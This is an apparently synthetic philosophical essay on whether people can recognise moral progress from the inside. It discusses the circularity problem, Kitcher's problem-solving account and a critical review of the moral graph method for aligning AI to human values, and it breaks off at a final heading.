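# Recognizing Moral Progress from the Inside: Can People Tell a Better Value from a Different One?

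## What separates moral progress from a mere change in values?

Moral progress is an improvement in moral beliefs, values, norms or practices, not just a change in them. The usual examples are the abolition of slavery, the end of foot-binding in China and the spread of votes for women. Thinkers of the European Enlightenment mostly believed that humanity was improving morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, that optimism gave way to near despair in the twentieth century, after two world wars and the colonial conquests. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) remark in *Moral progress* that for much of that century people saw their loss of belief in moral progress as an example of it. Philosophers returned to the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, and they now argue about what moral progress means and how anyone could know that it has happened.

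People who change their values usually think the new ones are better, even when they are worse. A man who hardens over the years and comes to despise the pity he felt at twenty will usually think he has stopped being naive. The feeling of having improved is therefore weak evidence of improvement, and people need something else to go on. They also have to judge from the inside, because they already hold the new value and have no neutral standard outside their own moral outlook to check it against.

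Musschenga and Meynen (2017) point out in *Moral Progress* that a change is progress only if the later state is better overall than the earlier one, so a patient does not make progress towards health just by regaining weight. They also require a causal link between the two states. An architect who alters a plan at random and happens to end up with a better house has not made progress in designing it. Even so, calling a change progress is a fairly modest claim. Charlie Blunden stresses in *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that it means only that things are better than they were. Someone can call votes for women progress and still complain about the inequalities that remain.

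### Better beliefs, better practices, better conditions

*The Idea of Moral Progress* (Moody-Adams, 1999) gives an influential account that separates progress in belief from progress in practices. On this account, beliefs improve when people gain a deeper grasp of a moral concept they already have, and practices improve when people apply that understanding in their behaviour or institutions.

Understanding a concept such as justice or responsibility more deeply means having a better grasp of which cases it covers and which features of a case bring it under the concept. Sauer and colleagues give an example that fits. People once tied responsibility mainly to whether someone had caused an outcome, and they now put more weight on whether he meant to. This change didn't require a new value, because people already wanted to hold the right person to account and came to see more clearly what that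 involved.

Progress of this sort is always local. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), Moody-Adams holds that people can say the world has become freer or more equal, relative to some conception of freedom or equality, but not that it has become better overall. One reason for caution is that most changes bring losses as well as gains. Modern societies gave people more individual freedom and, many say, less community and solidarity. It is far from clear that these can be weighed on a common scale, a problem philosophers call incommensurability. Without weighing them, Moody-Adams can still say that people understand justice better than they did.

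The idea that moral progress is a deeper understanding of an existing concept is attractive for anyone judging from the inside, since the people before the change had the concept too and might have come to see the later understanding as a better version of their own. But the word "deeper" is open to dispute. Someone who dislikes the change will say that others have twisted the concept or watered it down, and Musschenga and Meynen think philosophers would have to work out the notion of depth more fully before anyone could use it as a criterion.

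Julia Hermann, in *The dynamics of moral progress* (2019), agrees that progress is local but doubts that beliefs and practices can be separated so neatly. She thinks changes in the social, economic and epistemic conditions under which people act are the main driver of progress. An example from Jaeggi's *Précis* (2025) supports this view: science and technology reduced child mortality, which then helped make middle-class family life more intimate.

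Philosophers also disagree about whether a fall in child mortality is itself *moral* progress. They speak of narrow moral progress when people's moral attitudes improve, and of wide moral progress when conditions improve for other reasons. Murder in Europe began to decline sharply around 1450, apparently mainly because states got better at keeping the peace. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, do not count this as moral progress in the strict sense, because it did not result from people exercising or improving their moral capacities. Lumer (2025), in *Moral progress*, finds that too strict. He judges an institution by its effect on people's well-being, not by its founders' motives, which historians often cannot establish anyway.

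For people judging from the inside, the dispute matters less than it might seem. When fewer children die, parents can see the improvement by a value they already held. People who begin to live up to a principle they had long professed but ignored can also call the change an improvement by both their old standards and their new ones. It is harder to tell progress from mere change when the standards themselves have changed.

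### The circularity problem

In a hypothetical town, employers have by long custom given jobs to their relatives, and people there think of this as loyalty. Over a generation, they come to believe that a job should go to whoever would do it best, and they think of this as impartiality. If asked whether the change was an improvement, they will say yes, because nobody now loses a job to an employer's less capable relative.

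A second town might start with impartiality and end with loyalty. Its people would approve of their change too, saying that they used to treat their own cousins like strangers and have since learned what they owe their families. People in each town judge their change by the value they ended up with, so they see it as progress.

This is the circularity problem. The approval would have followed whichever way the change went, so it cannot tell anyone which way was up. Probability makes the point more exact. An observation supports a hypothesis only so far as it is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the observation is that people approve of their change, and two quantities matter:

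- P(approval | improvement), the chance that they approve if the change really was an improvement
- P(approval | mere difference), the chance that they approve if it was not

If people nearly always approve of the values they have come to hold, they will approve about as often after a mere change in values as after moral progress. Their approval is then almost no evidence of which one occurred.

Most Dutch people today would say that the Netherlands has made moral progress since the sixteenth century, but Musschenga and Meynen doubt that the Dutch of the sixteenth century would agree. People alive at the same time can disagree just as much. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey cited by Blunden, 94% of respondents in Sweden said that society should accept homosexuality, against 7% in Nigeria. Growing acceptance can therefore seem like obvious progress to most people in Sweden but not to most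 people in Nigeria.

Musschenga and Meynen use the term "evaluative base" for the moral beliefs, values and principles from which a judgement of progress starts. A speaker can often rely on a base shared with the audience. Somebody who wants to persuade the Dutch that their institutions have improved may start from Dutch moral tradition, while persuading a wider audience requires a wider base, such as human rights. But a shared base doesn't help people who are asking whether a change in part of their own base was progress.

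People hold more than one value, which the example of the towns obscures. Those who moved from loyalty to impartiality still care about honesty, about their children and about not humiliating anyone. These commitments give them some basis for judging the change from the inside without relying on impartiality itself.

### What makes a change progress, and what merely indicates it

If everyone in an office believes that a meeting is at three, that is good evidence that it is, but the meeting is at three because whoever called it chose that time. Blunden uses this sort of comparison to explain the role of agreement in ethics. Nearly everyone now thinks that slavery is wrong, which is good but defeasible evidence for that judgement (further facts could overturn it), but their agreement isn't what makes slavery wrong.

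A criterion is what makes a change progress, while an indicator accompanies progress often enough to be worth consulting. An objection that refutes one may do little to the other. For example, whole societies have agreed on dreadful things. This refutes agreement as a criterion of a view's being right, but as an objection to using agreement as an indicator, it shows only that the indicator is imperfect.

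A procedure can help people find the right outcome, or it can be what makes an outcome right. The political philosopher John Rawls drew this distinction for justice, and *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) applies it to moral change. A criminal trial is a way of finding out whether the defendant committed the crime, and even a well-run trial can convict an innocent person, because the correct verdict depends on what the defendant did. In a fair lottery, whoever wins is the rightful winner, because no further fact settles who ought to have won. If moral change is like a trial, then a procedure such as open discussion tends to lead to progress, but what progress is still needs a separate explanation. If it is like a lottery, then a change counts as progress simply because people arrived at it in the right way.

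The lottery model appeals to people judging from the inside because they would need to check only how their values changed. But its defenders must explain why moral progress matters, and why anyone has a duty to bring it about, without relying on anything beyond the procedure. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* concludes that it is an open question whether they can.

### Results and processes, goals and problems

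People can judge a change by comparing how things stood before and after it, or by looking at how it happened, for instance whether people learned from experience or gave in to threats. Jaeggi firmly favours the second approach. She sees progress as a way of changing in which people solve problems and learn as they go, and regression as what happens when something systematically blocks that learning. She does not think people must know what is good before they can recognise progress.

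She combines this with a second idea, about where to measure progress from. A hiker bound for a summit makes progress by getting closer to it, and needs to know her destination to tell whether she is on the right path. Much progress has no destination set in advance. The inventor of the wheel did not have the racing car in mind. People got out of one difficulty, which led them into others, and they dealt with those in turn. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this "progress from", in contrast with "progress to", and the announcement of his lecture at Temple University describes it as solving some of the problems of one's current state.

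The two ideas are independent, although they often occur together. People can judge whether a problem has gone away by looking at the result, without needing a final goal.

The idea of progress from a problem suits people inside a society fairly well because they can use it without knowing where morality is heading. But it does not remove the circularity by itself. In the first town, capable outsiders complained that they never got work, and the change ended that. In the second, suppose old people complained that relatives they had fed and housed for years would do nothing for them, and the change ended that too. Both towns solved a problem, but someone still has to judge whether each problem was a moral one and whether solving it was worth what was given up.

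### Where a test might come from

Under several proposals, whether a change counts as progress depends on something other than the new value itself. Kitcher asks whether the change solved a moral problem that people really had. Elizabeth Anderson asks whether the process that led to the change corrected a bias, especially one that comes with unaccountable power. Another test is whether the people burdened by a norm got a proper hearing. Buchanan and Powell point to inclusivity, the extension of moral standing and concern beyond one's own group. Some psychologists hold that moral thinking develops through stages, so a change might also count as progress because it brought someone to a later stage.

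Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, say a change is progress if it brings people closer to the truth. They may be right, but this doesn't give people living through a change anything they can check. Musschenga and Meynen found no workable test in the debate over realism, which concerns how to explain moral progress, not how to detect it.

### What it takes to certify a change

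Certifying a change means giving the people who changed a reason to think it an improvement, one that does not simply restate their new value. As a rough check, a reason certifies a change only if people who had gone the other way would probably have lacked it. In the example of the two towns, "We are less nepotistic now" fails because the second town can make a matching claim about family. Suppose instead that people in the first town changed their minds after listening to the applicants they used to turn away, while those in the second changed theirs after one family bought the mill and the newspaper. The first town can cite this difference without mentioning impartiality.

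Blunden describes an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Smyth about support for free choice, equal opportunity and tolerance, which researchers on the World Values Survey call emancipative values. The survey has covered almost a hundred countries over forty years. People's wealth, education and social connections predict their support for these values better than their region or religious tradition does. Smyth argues that such conditions favour justified beliefs in mathematics and science, and that it would be odd if they did the opposite in morals. His argument doesn't assume that emancipative values are correct, which would be circular. Blunden concedes that it won't convince someone who thinks that poverty, or life in a small, close circle, teaches more about right and wrong than schooling does.

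An argument can be open to that sort of doubt and still certify a change as moral progress. It needs to offer a reason that should make those who changed somewhat more confident that they improved, and that they would give up if the facts turned out otherwise. It does not need to prove the improvement, win over everyone who still holds the old value, or rest on knowledge of what a perfect morality would look like. A stricter standard would be especially strange for morality. If moral progress has happened at all, then people before it were deeply wrong about morality, and so, as Sauer and colleagues note, nobody can easily rule out that people are deeply wrong now.

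## What do people judge when they say one value is wiser than another?

Developers who train an AI system have to decide which values it should act on, and people disagree about values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that a vote would pick the most popular values and ignore what people learn as their values change. They propose moral graph elicitation, which asks people whether a change from one value to another made someone wiser. The answers go into a moral graph, where an arrow from one value to another means that most people asked thought the second was wiser in a given context.

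The method needs ordinary people to judge in a few minutes whether one value is better than another or merely different, which philosophers find hard to do.

### From an interview to a values card

A participant starts by choosing one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used when they stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

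A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider when it answers. People usually reply with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot asks follow-up questions. It may ask what good thing the rule protects, or ask for a story about a time the participant lived by it. Someone who begins with "talk to your religious leader" might turn out to care that the girl has older and wiser people to go to.

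The interview is meant to find out what people pay attention to when they choose. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. A woman picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend will check that it is open, and she may also look for somewhere quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something she cherishes.

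The chatbot writes up the result as a values card with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to attend to. The list matters most, as Klingefjord (2024) explained in a short talk, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, using the example of honesty. One honest person notices how her words feel as she says them, another worries that listeners will read more into his words than he intended, and a third checks the evidence. The method treats these as three different values, though all three people would call theirs honesty.

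In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card. When a new card matched an existing one, the system showed the participant the existing card instead, and 95% later felt that it represented them well. These results assume that the interview uncovers a value rather than planting one, which is not a safe assumption. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that even brief conversations with a chatbot can cause lasting changes in people's moral values.

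### From a story to an arrow

GPT-4 next looks for pairs of cards in which the second value could be a wiser version of the first, and writes a story about a person who moved from the first to the second. To do this, it names something both values are about, states what the person came to understand about the first value, and works out how the things they used to attend to look in light of the second. The system gives each participant three stories about values that resemble their own. For each story, the participant judges whether the person became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.

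Klingefjord and colleagues call value A wiser than value B for a person in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B there. This might be because A clarified what was important about B, or because A balanced B with other important values. For example, a doctor who has always told patients the blunt truth might learn to find out first how much each of them wants to know. She no longer needs the old rule, because the new one already covers the cases in which bluntness is right.

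No longer needing an old value is, by itself, a weak test of whether the new one is wiser, since a man who has come to despise pity no longer needs pity either. The definition excludes him only through the reasons it gives for no longer needing the old value. To apply those reasons, someone must already judge that the new value improved on the old one by "clarifying" it or balancing it "adequately".

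Still, this is a better question than which value people prefer, because it tests the new value against what mattered about the old one. The hardened man would struggle to say what used to matter to him about pity and whether contempt takes care of it. A person judging from the inside can ask this question without a neutral standard, and some changes in values will fail the test.

It is less clear whether participants ask themselves that question. They see the word "wiser" and a story, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the story only makes people more likely to take the word in the intended sense. The definition also concerns someone who has learned to live by the new value and knows whether she misses the old one, while a participant may never have lived by either. Participants therefore judge whether a fictional person's account of having learned something is believable.

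If a majority of those who judge a story say yes, the graph gets an arrow. Edelman and Klingefjord give a stricter rule in *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the same trial from the Meaning Alignment Institute, the research group behind the method. They drop an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way or if the answers vary too widely. They also list four possible answers instead of three, one of which is that the two values are separate concerns.

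Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning values for each context with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it, and a value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values. The Meaning Alignment Institute explained the reasoning in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the August 2023 post that set out the design. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then Alice's vote can count towards Carla's value too. Alice has never considered Carla's value, but she has in effect said that Betty is wise about this subject.

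This lets good but unfamiliar values rise, and in the trial, the value most often put forward by women who had considered an abortion climbed the ranking as votes came in. But Alice may have liked Betty's value because it keeps something that Carla's drops. Klingefjord and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold for at least one step along the graph and needs more research beyond that.

### Discipline, curiosity and the family

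Klingefjord and colleagues explain what a gain in wisdom is with an example from the parenting question. One participant's card had ChatGPT inspire and instil discipline, and it listed role models, strategies for instilling discipline and the sense of achievement that disciplined action brings. Another card had ChatGPT spark genuine curiosity by noticing when the user's eyes light up and looking for chances to guide the user towards their passions.

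In GPT-4's analysis, both values were really about achievement and personal growth, and curiosity could drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. It then wrote a first-person story whose narrator used to think discipline was the key to success and stuck to routines, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. After a casual conversation with a friend about astronomy, the narrator spent hours reading about the subject without having to force it, and concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow and achieve. Participants agreed that this was a gain in wisdom, so the graph has an arrow from discipline to curiosity where motivation is an issue.

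A third value on the same question was fostering a healthy family environment. Participants agreed that neither this nor curiosity was better than the other. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that someone who moved from curiosity to family life would have decided that some other fundamental good mattered to them. They call this a shift in focus, which the graph is not supposed to record as an improvement.

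The distinction between a better value and a different one makes sense, and people do seem to recognise it. However, it depends on what one takes the first value to be for. If discipline is for achievement, then curiosity may well lead to it with less misery. But many parents want a child to learn to do things he finds dull, such as homework, and curiosity doesn't help with that. For them, the move from discipline to curiosity is also a shift in focus, and it loses something. Conversely, if curiosity and family life are described as two routes to a happy childhood, a move between them can seem like a gain. In the discipline story, GPT-4 chose the description before any participant had seen the two values side by side.

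The story is also only loosely related to the question. The parent asked about a boy who won't do his homework, the cards concern how ChatGPT should treat its user, and the narrator is someone who took up astronomy. A reader could agree that the narrator became wiser and still doubt that this helps with a boy who already has a passion for the computer.

### What 500 people agreed on

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people who matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. After the system merged duplicate cards, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with one small cycle, a loop in which each value was judged wiser than the one before it. The researchers ignored the arrows in that cycle when they ranked the values.

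Each arrow got few votes. Five hundred people judging three stories each can give at most 1,500 answers, or about 15 per published arrow. The average must be lower if some answers went to stories that never became arrows, and the votes were probably uneven because people saw stories close to their own concerns. Suppose ten out of fifteen people say yes. By the usual statistical estimate, the share of all Americans who would say yes could be anywhere from about 42% to 85%, so a clear majority of voters could say yes even if most Americans would not. In the October 2023 report, only 71 possible arrows had enough votes to consider, and Edelman and Klingefjord dropped two of them because people disagreed about the direction. Perhaps the later figure of 100 includes arrows with weaker support, though neither account explains the difference.

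The graph has only one cycle, which is some evidence that people share a sense of which values are wiser, but weaker evidence than it appears. The 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 arrows can join fewer than 3% of them, so a cycle had few chances to form. Also, GPT-4 proposed the transitions. If its proposals followed a consistent ordering of values from less to more wise, and participants mostly approved what they read, the graph would have almost no cycles even if participants had no such ordering of their own.

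The finding about political parties is more impressive. Edelman and Klingefjord searched the data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values but both thought a third value wiser than their own, and they report many of these. This is evidence of agreement about how a chatbot should talk to the girl, which participants could reach without agreeing about abortion.

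Participants in the trial saw their own value in the finished graph, beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. In the trial's best-known result, 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. Elsewhere, the paper reporting the trial describes the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the share who found both the process and the output fair. The question about position supports only the first and weakest of these three claims, because someone can think her value got a fair hearing and still think the others judged wrongly.

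About 89% of participants also felt well represented by the process, 70% had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. To see whether this was unusual, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two comparison studies with 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. One study repeated a project in which the AI company Anthropic had asked the public to help pick rules for its chatbot. The other used the abortion question, with 25 opening replies from the main trial as its first statements. The moral graph process scored higher on every question they compared, including whether people trusted it. However, fifteen minutes with an attentive interviewer is bound to feel more personal than voting on strangers' statements, so the comparison can't separate the effect of asking about wisdom from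 the effect of being listened to.

Participants saw a mixture of cards from their own question and the other two, and picked the ones that would be wise to apply. They chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But the cards could also be so agreeable that they seem to suit any question, in which case a vote for one means little.

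None of these figures directly measures whether a change from one value to another is an improvement. As in the two towns, people might have approved either way, here because GPT-4 described each change warmly. To tell the difference, the trial needed some cases where people should not approve, such as equally persuasive stories for the opposite change. Klingefjord and colleagues report no such test.

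### Where the method stops

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge some of these weaknesses themselves. They point out that the stories carry GPT-4's biases and that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people, and they suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' own conversations. They tested only Americans. They also worry that the best value for a person may not be the best one for an AI in the same position, for example as a therapist. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) gives this worry some support, since it starts from studies showing that people do not always judge humans and AI systems alike.

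Edelman and Klingefjord advise against using the method for conflicts in which one side must lose, which is the limit that matters most for moral progress. The design filters out such conflicts: the interview focuses on personal values and sets political goals aside, the word "wise" discourages people from voting for their own group's interests, and the comparison of values assumes that some balance between them exists. Where real disagreement remains, as it did about 4% of the time, the graph has no arrow. A developer may find that acceptable when choosing how a chatbot should talk to worried parents. But in the conflict over abolishing slavery, one side had to lose. A procedure for finding a value both sides can call wiser would have had trouble with slaveholders, and might have produced agreement on kinder treatment of slaves rather than abolition.

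### After the first graph

In October 2023 Edelman and Klingefjord planned to go much further, with a graph of 100 cases, participants from around the world, and a version of ChatGPT trained on the graph. They warned that satisfaction would probably fall once a moral graph had real-world effects that some people disliked. Klingefjord later raised money for an open-source model. His grant page, *Wise AI*, describes a plan to train the model on synthetic data generated by a language model and have crowd workers evaluate the result. He closed the grant with a note that other sources had paid for the work, and gave no results there. *Research Applications*, an undated list of projects from the Meaning Alignment Institute, also proposes a moral graph, then unfunded, for the dispute over housing policy in San Francisco. Housing would be a hard test because homeowners and renters can both lose a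 great deal.

Work since then has been mostly theoretical. Edelman and colleagues use the method as a case study to argue more broadly that AI systems need structured descriptions of values. They argue that a plain list of preferences makes the turn against slavery look arbitrary because it leaves out the reasons that would justify the change. They propose counting a new value as an improvement when, for instance, it corrects an error or omission in the old one from the perspective of the person who holds it. As in the original definition, this judgement is made from the inside. They acknowledge that few implementations exist and leave open whether moral graphs can work for larger and more diverse populations.

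In 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute turned much of its attention to economics, including AI agents that would bargain for large groups of consumers. In the institute's February 2026 post *Model Integrity and Character*, Klingefjord praises the detailed account of honesty in the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe the character of its model Claude. But he objects that the constitution has no formal account of how values relate to one another or how anyone should revise them, which arrows between values were meant to provide. The institute's posts up to that month include no second graph built from people's answers, so the 500 Americans and their three stories each are still the main evidence of how people make these judgements.

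## Is a change progress because it solves a moral problem?

Participants in the moral graph trial judged whether a new value was wiser than an old one. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, instead asks what was going wrong while people lived by the old value, and counts the change as progress if it fixed that. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he bases his account of moral problems on morality's original purpose. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he describes a kind of conversation that people could use to identify and resolve moral problems.

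### The job that morality does

Kitcher's story begins with ancestors who lived in small groups and were capable of what he calls psychological altruism, acting in someone else's interest simply because it was in that person's interest. Their altruism had limits, and when they stood to gain enough by cheating, they cheated and then had to make peace. Chimpanzees have the same trouble. When their group is under stress, they spend up to six hours a day huddled together and grooming, as the philosopher Amia Srinivasan recounted in her 2012 review of the book for the London Review of Books.

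Kitcher thinks humans found a better remedy some fifty thousand years ago, when they learned to hold back selfish impulses by following norms. At first they did so because they feared punishment, and later because they respected an authority or admired an exemplary person. He regards morality as a social technology that, like other technologies, brought new difficulties. People met these with further refinements, which Kitcher (2012) calls "experiments of living," a phrase borrowed from John Stuart Mill. For Kitcher, a change is progress when it makes morality better at its original function of remedying failures of altruism. He also explains moral truth in terms of progress, so that true moral beliefs are the ones people keep as they continue to make progress.

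This would give people inside a society something to check. In the town where employers stopped favouring their relatives, people could ask, without assuming that impartiality is right, whether they now respond better to one another's needs.

Srinivasan objects that a society might also ease its tensions through fascism or genocide. Kitcher argues that only a way of making decisions that treats people as equals is coherent enough to sustain itself. She answers that obedience to a dictator sustains itself very well. Her objection is serious if morality's purpose is to keep the peace, but weaker if its purpose is to make people respond to one another's needs, since a dictator who silences his subjects hasn't done that.

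Srinivasan also thinks Kitcher confuses what caused a moral change with what justified it. He explains feminism partly by people learning that women brought up differently wanted things society had denied them, that they found satisfaction in those things, and that family life survived. She thinks this explains at most how feminism spread, and that feminism is justified because men and women are equal.

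She may be right about justification. But "men and women are equal" is the new value itself, so people who have just come to believe it can't use it to show that the change was progress. The facts Kitcher lists are a little evidence that it was, because a man who held the old view could have checked them, and he probably already cared whether his daughters were happy.

### Who decides what morality is for?

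Kitcher's account requires morality to have one main function, which other philosophers doubt anyone can identify. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, argue that morality began well before the failures of altruism that Kitcher thinks it arose to remedy. Testini (2024), in *Progresso morale ed evoluzione*, accepts Kitcher's history but asks why the original function should be the one that matters. Moral talk has probably acquired other functions since. In modern democracies it may divide people more than it unites them, and politicians who reject compromise in moral terms seem to improve their chances of re-election.

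One possible answer is that the original function helped groups to survive and prosper. Testini points out that this isn't always good, for instance if the group is an aggressive society that lives by slavery. He also describes a case where serving the function might make people worse off. In places without police or courts, people often live by codes of honour, and a man who answers every insult with violence discourages others from robbing him. Giving up the code would make people more responsive to one another, so Kitcher should call it progress. But if nobody else keeps order, it might also leave them unprotected against their neighbours.

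In *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, Benedict Lane points out that the original problem is also ambiguous. Early humans may have wanted to avoid the unpleasantness of quarrels, which is a matter of self-interest, or to become more altruistic for its own sake, which is the only one of the two that is clearly a moral aim. Lane thinks people began with the self-interested problem, and that altruism became a goal in its own right once they had invented morality. Buchanan and Powell remark that it always makes sense to ask whether coping with failures of altruism is all that people should ultimately care about.

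A historian of early humans could tell the townspeople what morality once did, but they would still have to decide whether it should do that now. If they decide by the values they now hold, their reasoning is circular again. People in the second town, which moved from impartiality to family loyalty, could say that morality's original function was to hold a small group together and that loyalty does this better, so early human history doesn't obviously favour the first town.

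### A conversation with rules

Kitcher's *Moral Progress* gives the evolutionary story much less room. Testini notes that Kitcher now speaks of limited responsiveness, meaning people's limited ability to take in others' needs and points of view, instead of limited altruism. Kitcher says a piano student makes progress without getting closer to some Ideal Pianist, and societies can likewise progress by overcoming their difficulties. His models are the abolition of slavery, the widening of opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. The last came quickly, but he thinks the first two were needlessly slow and that a better method would have sped them up.

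Kitcher calls the method democratic contractualism. Everyone the matter affects takes part or has a representative, and the participants have the best information available and treat one another with sympathy and as equals. Kellogg's (2022) review of the book, *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists eleven principles that spell this out.

In the town where employers hire their relatives, the process would begin with a complaint. An outsider resents that accepted morality allows employers to pass her over, which is enough to make the situation problematic at first sight. The townspeople then decide whether her complaint is urgent. It is urgent if well-informed representatives of the town's various perspectives, ready to sympathise with her, would put it among the matters to look into. They can't look into everything at once, but they mustn't pass over a complaint that they all rank higher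 than one they take up.

Next, employers, their relatives and the outsiders all make proposals. Everyone has to stick to the best available evidence, so an employer can't argue that outsiders are lazy if the evidence is against him. The town then tries a proposal, perhaps opening half of all vacancies to anyone for a year. A proposal resolves the problem if an ideal conversation that represented the perspectives of people in both the old situation and the new one would endorse the move between them. All of them must be able to accept the move, so a majority isn't enough.

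This test is more demanding than asking the townspeople whether they approve of how they now live. The old people who fed and housed their relatives for years also have a stake in hiring, and a conversation that included them might lead to open hiring together with a duty to support ageing kin. Neither town has this arrangement, so both could find that they had got something wrong. The conversation may also leave some questions open, and Kitcher accepts that traditions can progress in different directions without one being ahead of the other.

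But a lot depends on who participates. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, points to a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. Abolition, for example, affects slaveholders. A slaveholder who joins the conversation with his current views will refuse to endorse it, but if he must first come to see slaves as his equals, he will hardly be a slaveholder any more by the time he joins.

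According to Testini, Srinivasan makes a related objection in her comment on the lectures. People must already accept a principle of moral equality to take part in the ideal conversation, so Kitcher has put a moral truth into a method that was supposed to do without one. Kitcher replies that greater responsiveness is what morality was originally for, and that he is only looking for explicit methods of continuing the job. Testini takes him to be conceding that the method has moral assumptions, but defending them as part of morality itself. Kitcher's reply also brings back the question of who decides what morality is for.

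Agreement among people talking as equals is better evidence of progress for some changes than for others. People who have just come to believe in human equality learn little from hearing that people talking as equals would endorse abolition, because the rules of the conversation nearly guarantee it. The rules don't settle whether an employer may prefer his nephew, so they would learn more from an endorsement of open hiring.

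### Would people keep the change?

Even a good conversation can reach a wrong conclusion, since later participants may know something that earlier ones didn't. Kitcher therefore says that progress "happens when justification sticks". His exact criterion is that a change in moral practice is progressive if and only if people would keep it through an indefinitely continued series of justified resolutions.

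Nobody inside the series could know that a change meets this criterion, because at any time people have seen only a limited number of reviews, and the next one might overturn it even if the earlier ones upheld it. A single justified reversal would show that the change wasn't progressive, but since no real conversation is ideal, people can't be certain that a reversal was justified.

People can still have evidence that a change was progress. Suppose that a merely different change has probability *q* of surviving each review, that the reviews are independent, and that a truly progressive change always survives. After *n* reviews, a progressive change is 1/*q*ⁿ times as likely to have survived as a merely different one. If *q* is 0.8, ten reviews give a ratio of about nine, which is fairly good evidence. If *q* is 0.99, because people nearly always approve of the values they grew up with, ten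 reviews give a ratio of only 1.1. How long a value has lasted therefore matters less than whether the reviewers might have rejected it. Real reviews are also far from independent, because the same schools and newspapers shape the reviewers each time.

Kitcher's criterion is awkward for partial reforms. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to women over thirty who met a property qualification, and in 1928 it extended the vote to women on the same terms as men. People did not keep the 1918 rule, so the criterion implies that it was not progress, which seems wrong. Kitcher could reasonably reply that people kept votes for women, but then whether a change meets the criterion depends on how one describes it.

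Reversals are another difficulty for Kitcher's criterion. Susan Neiman, who commented on the lectures in "Progress, Regress, and Power", holds in *Left Is Not Woke* (2023) that history contains both progress and regress. Kitcher's criterion allows for this, since only justified resolutions count and a reversal imposed by force proves nothing. But it also lets people protect a change they like by calling every reversal of it unjustified. When the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, Kellogg counted the decision among the signs of a conservative turn that Kitcher had yet to address. Many Americans saw it as the correction of a mistake. Kitcher's criterion can settle which it was only if we know what an ideal conversation would conclude, and the two sides disagree about that.

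### Does the procedure make the change progress?

Kitcher's conversation might be either an imperfect or a pure procedure, in terms that Lane takes from Rawls. An imperfect procedure, such as a criminal trial, tends to find the right result, whereas a pure one, such as a fair lottery, makes its result right. Rawls's third kind, the perfect procedure, guarantees a result that is right by a separate standard, as when whoever cuts a cake has to take the last slice and so cuts equal ones. Lane reads Kitcher as a pure proceduralist because Kitcher says that justification emerges from moral inquiry and defines progress by how justified changes fare over time.

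One reason to doubt this reading is that Kitcher's tests concern what people *would* endorse, whereas in Rawls's standard examples somebody has to carry out the procedure. If a lottery would have picked Anna but nobody held it, she has no claim to the prize. The ideal conversation about slavery never took place, so if abolition was progress, that is presumably because of facts about slaves' lives that would have persuaded the participants. Those facts may then be what made abolition progress, and the conversation a way of bringing them to light.

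Lane thinks pure proceduralists would find it harder to explain why progress matters in itself than why people have a duty to bring it about. Alphabetising a bookshelf can't be moral progress because it hardly matters, while abolition mattered enormously. Pure proceduralists have to explain this difference without any standard beyond the procedure.

Kitcher could begin from a permanent human need, such as the need to live together despite limited sympathy, and argue that the conversation matters because it serves that need. He also has an account of a flourishing life, in which a person chooses her own plan, aims in large part to help others flourish, and has some success. Lane replies that this shows only why the conversation is in people's interest, because their plans will go better in a society that settles disputes this way. People who strive to act morally feel that they are trying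 to be good, not that they are managing the problems caused by limited sympathy. If moral progress is only the management of those problems, ordinary beliefs about it are mistaken.

Lane still sees a way forward for pure procedures. Shared practices can create facts, as they do with money and marriage, and he suggests, without taking the idea further, that a shared moral practice might create moral facts in a similar way.

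People who only want to certify a change as progress don't need a pure procedure. If the conversation is an imperfect procedure, it is an indicator of progress, and whatever it indicates can explain why progress matters. They still need some reason to believe that the indicator is reliable. Kitcher's evidence is that the great reforms of the past came about through something like this conversation, but the strength of that evidence depends on which past changes one takes as models.

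### When nobody complains

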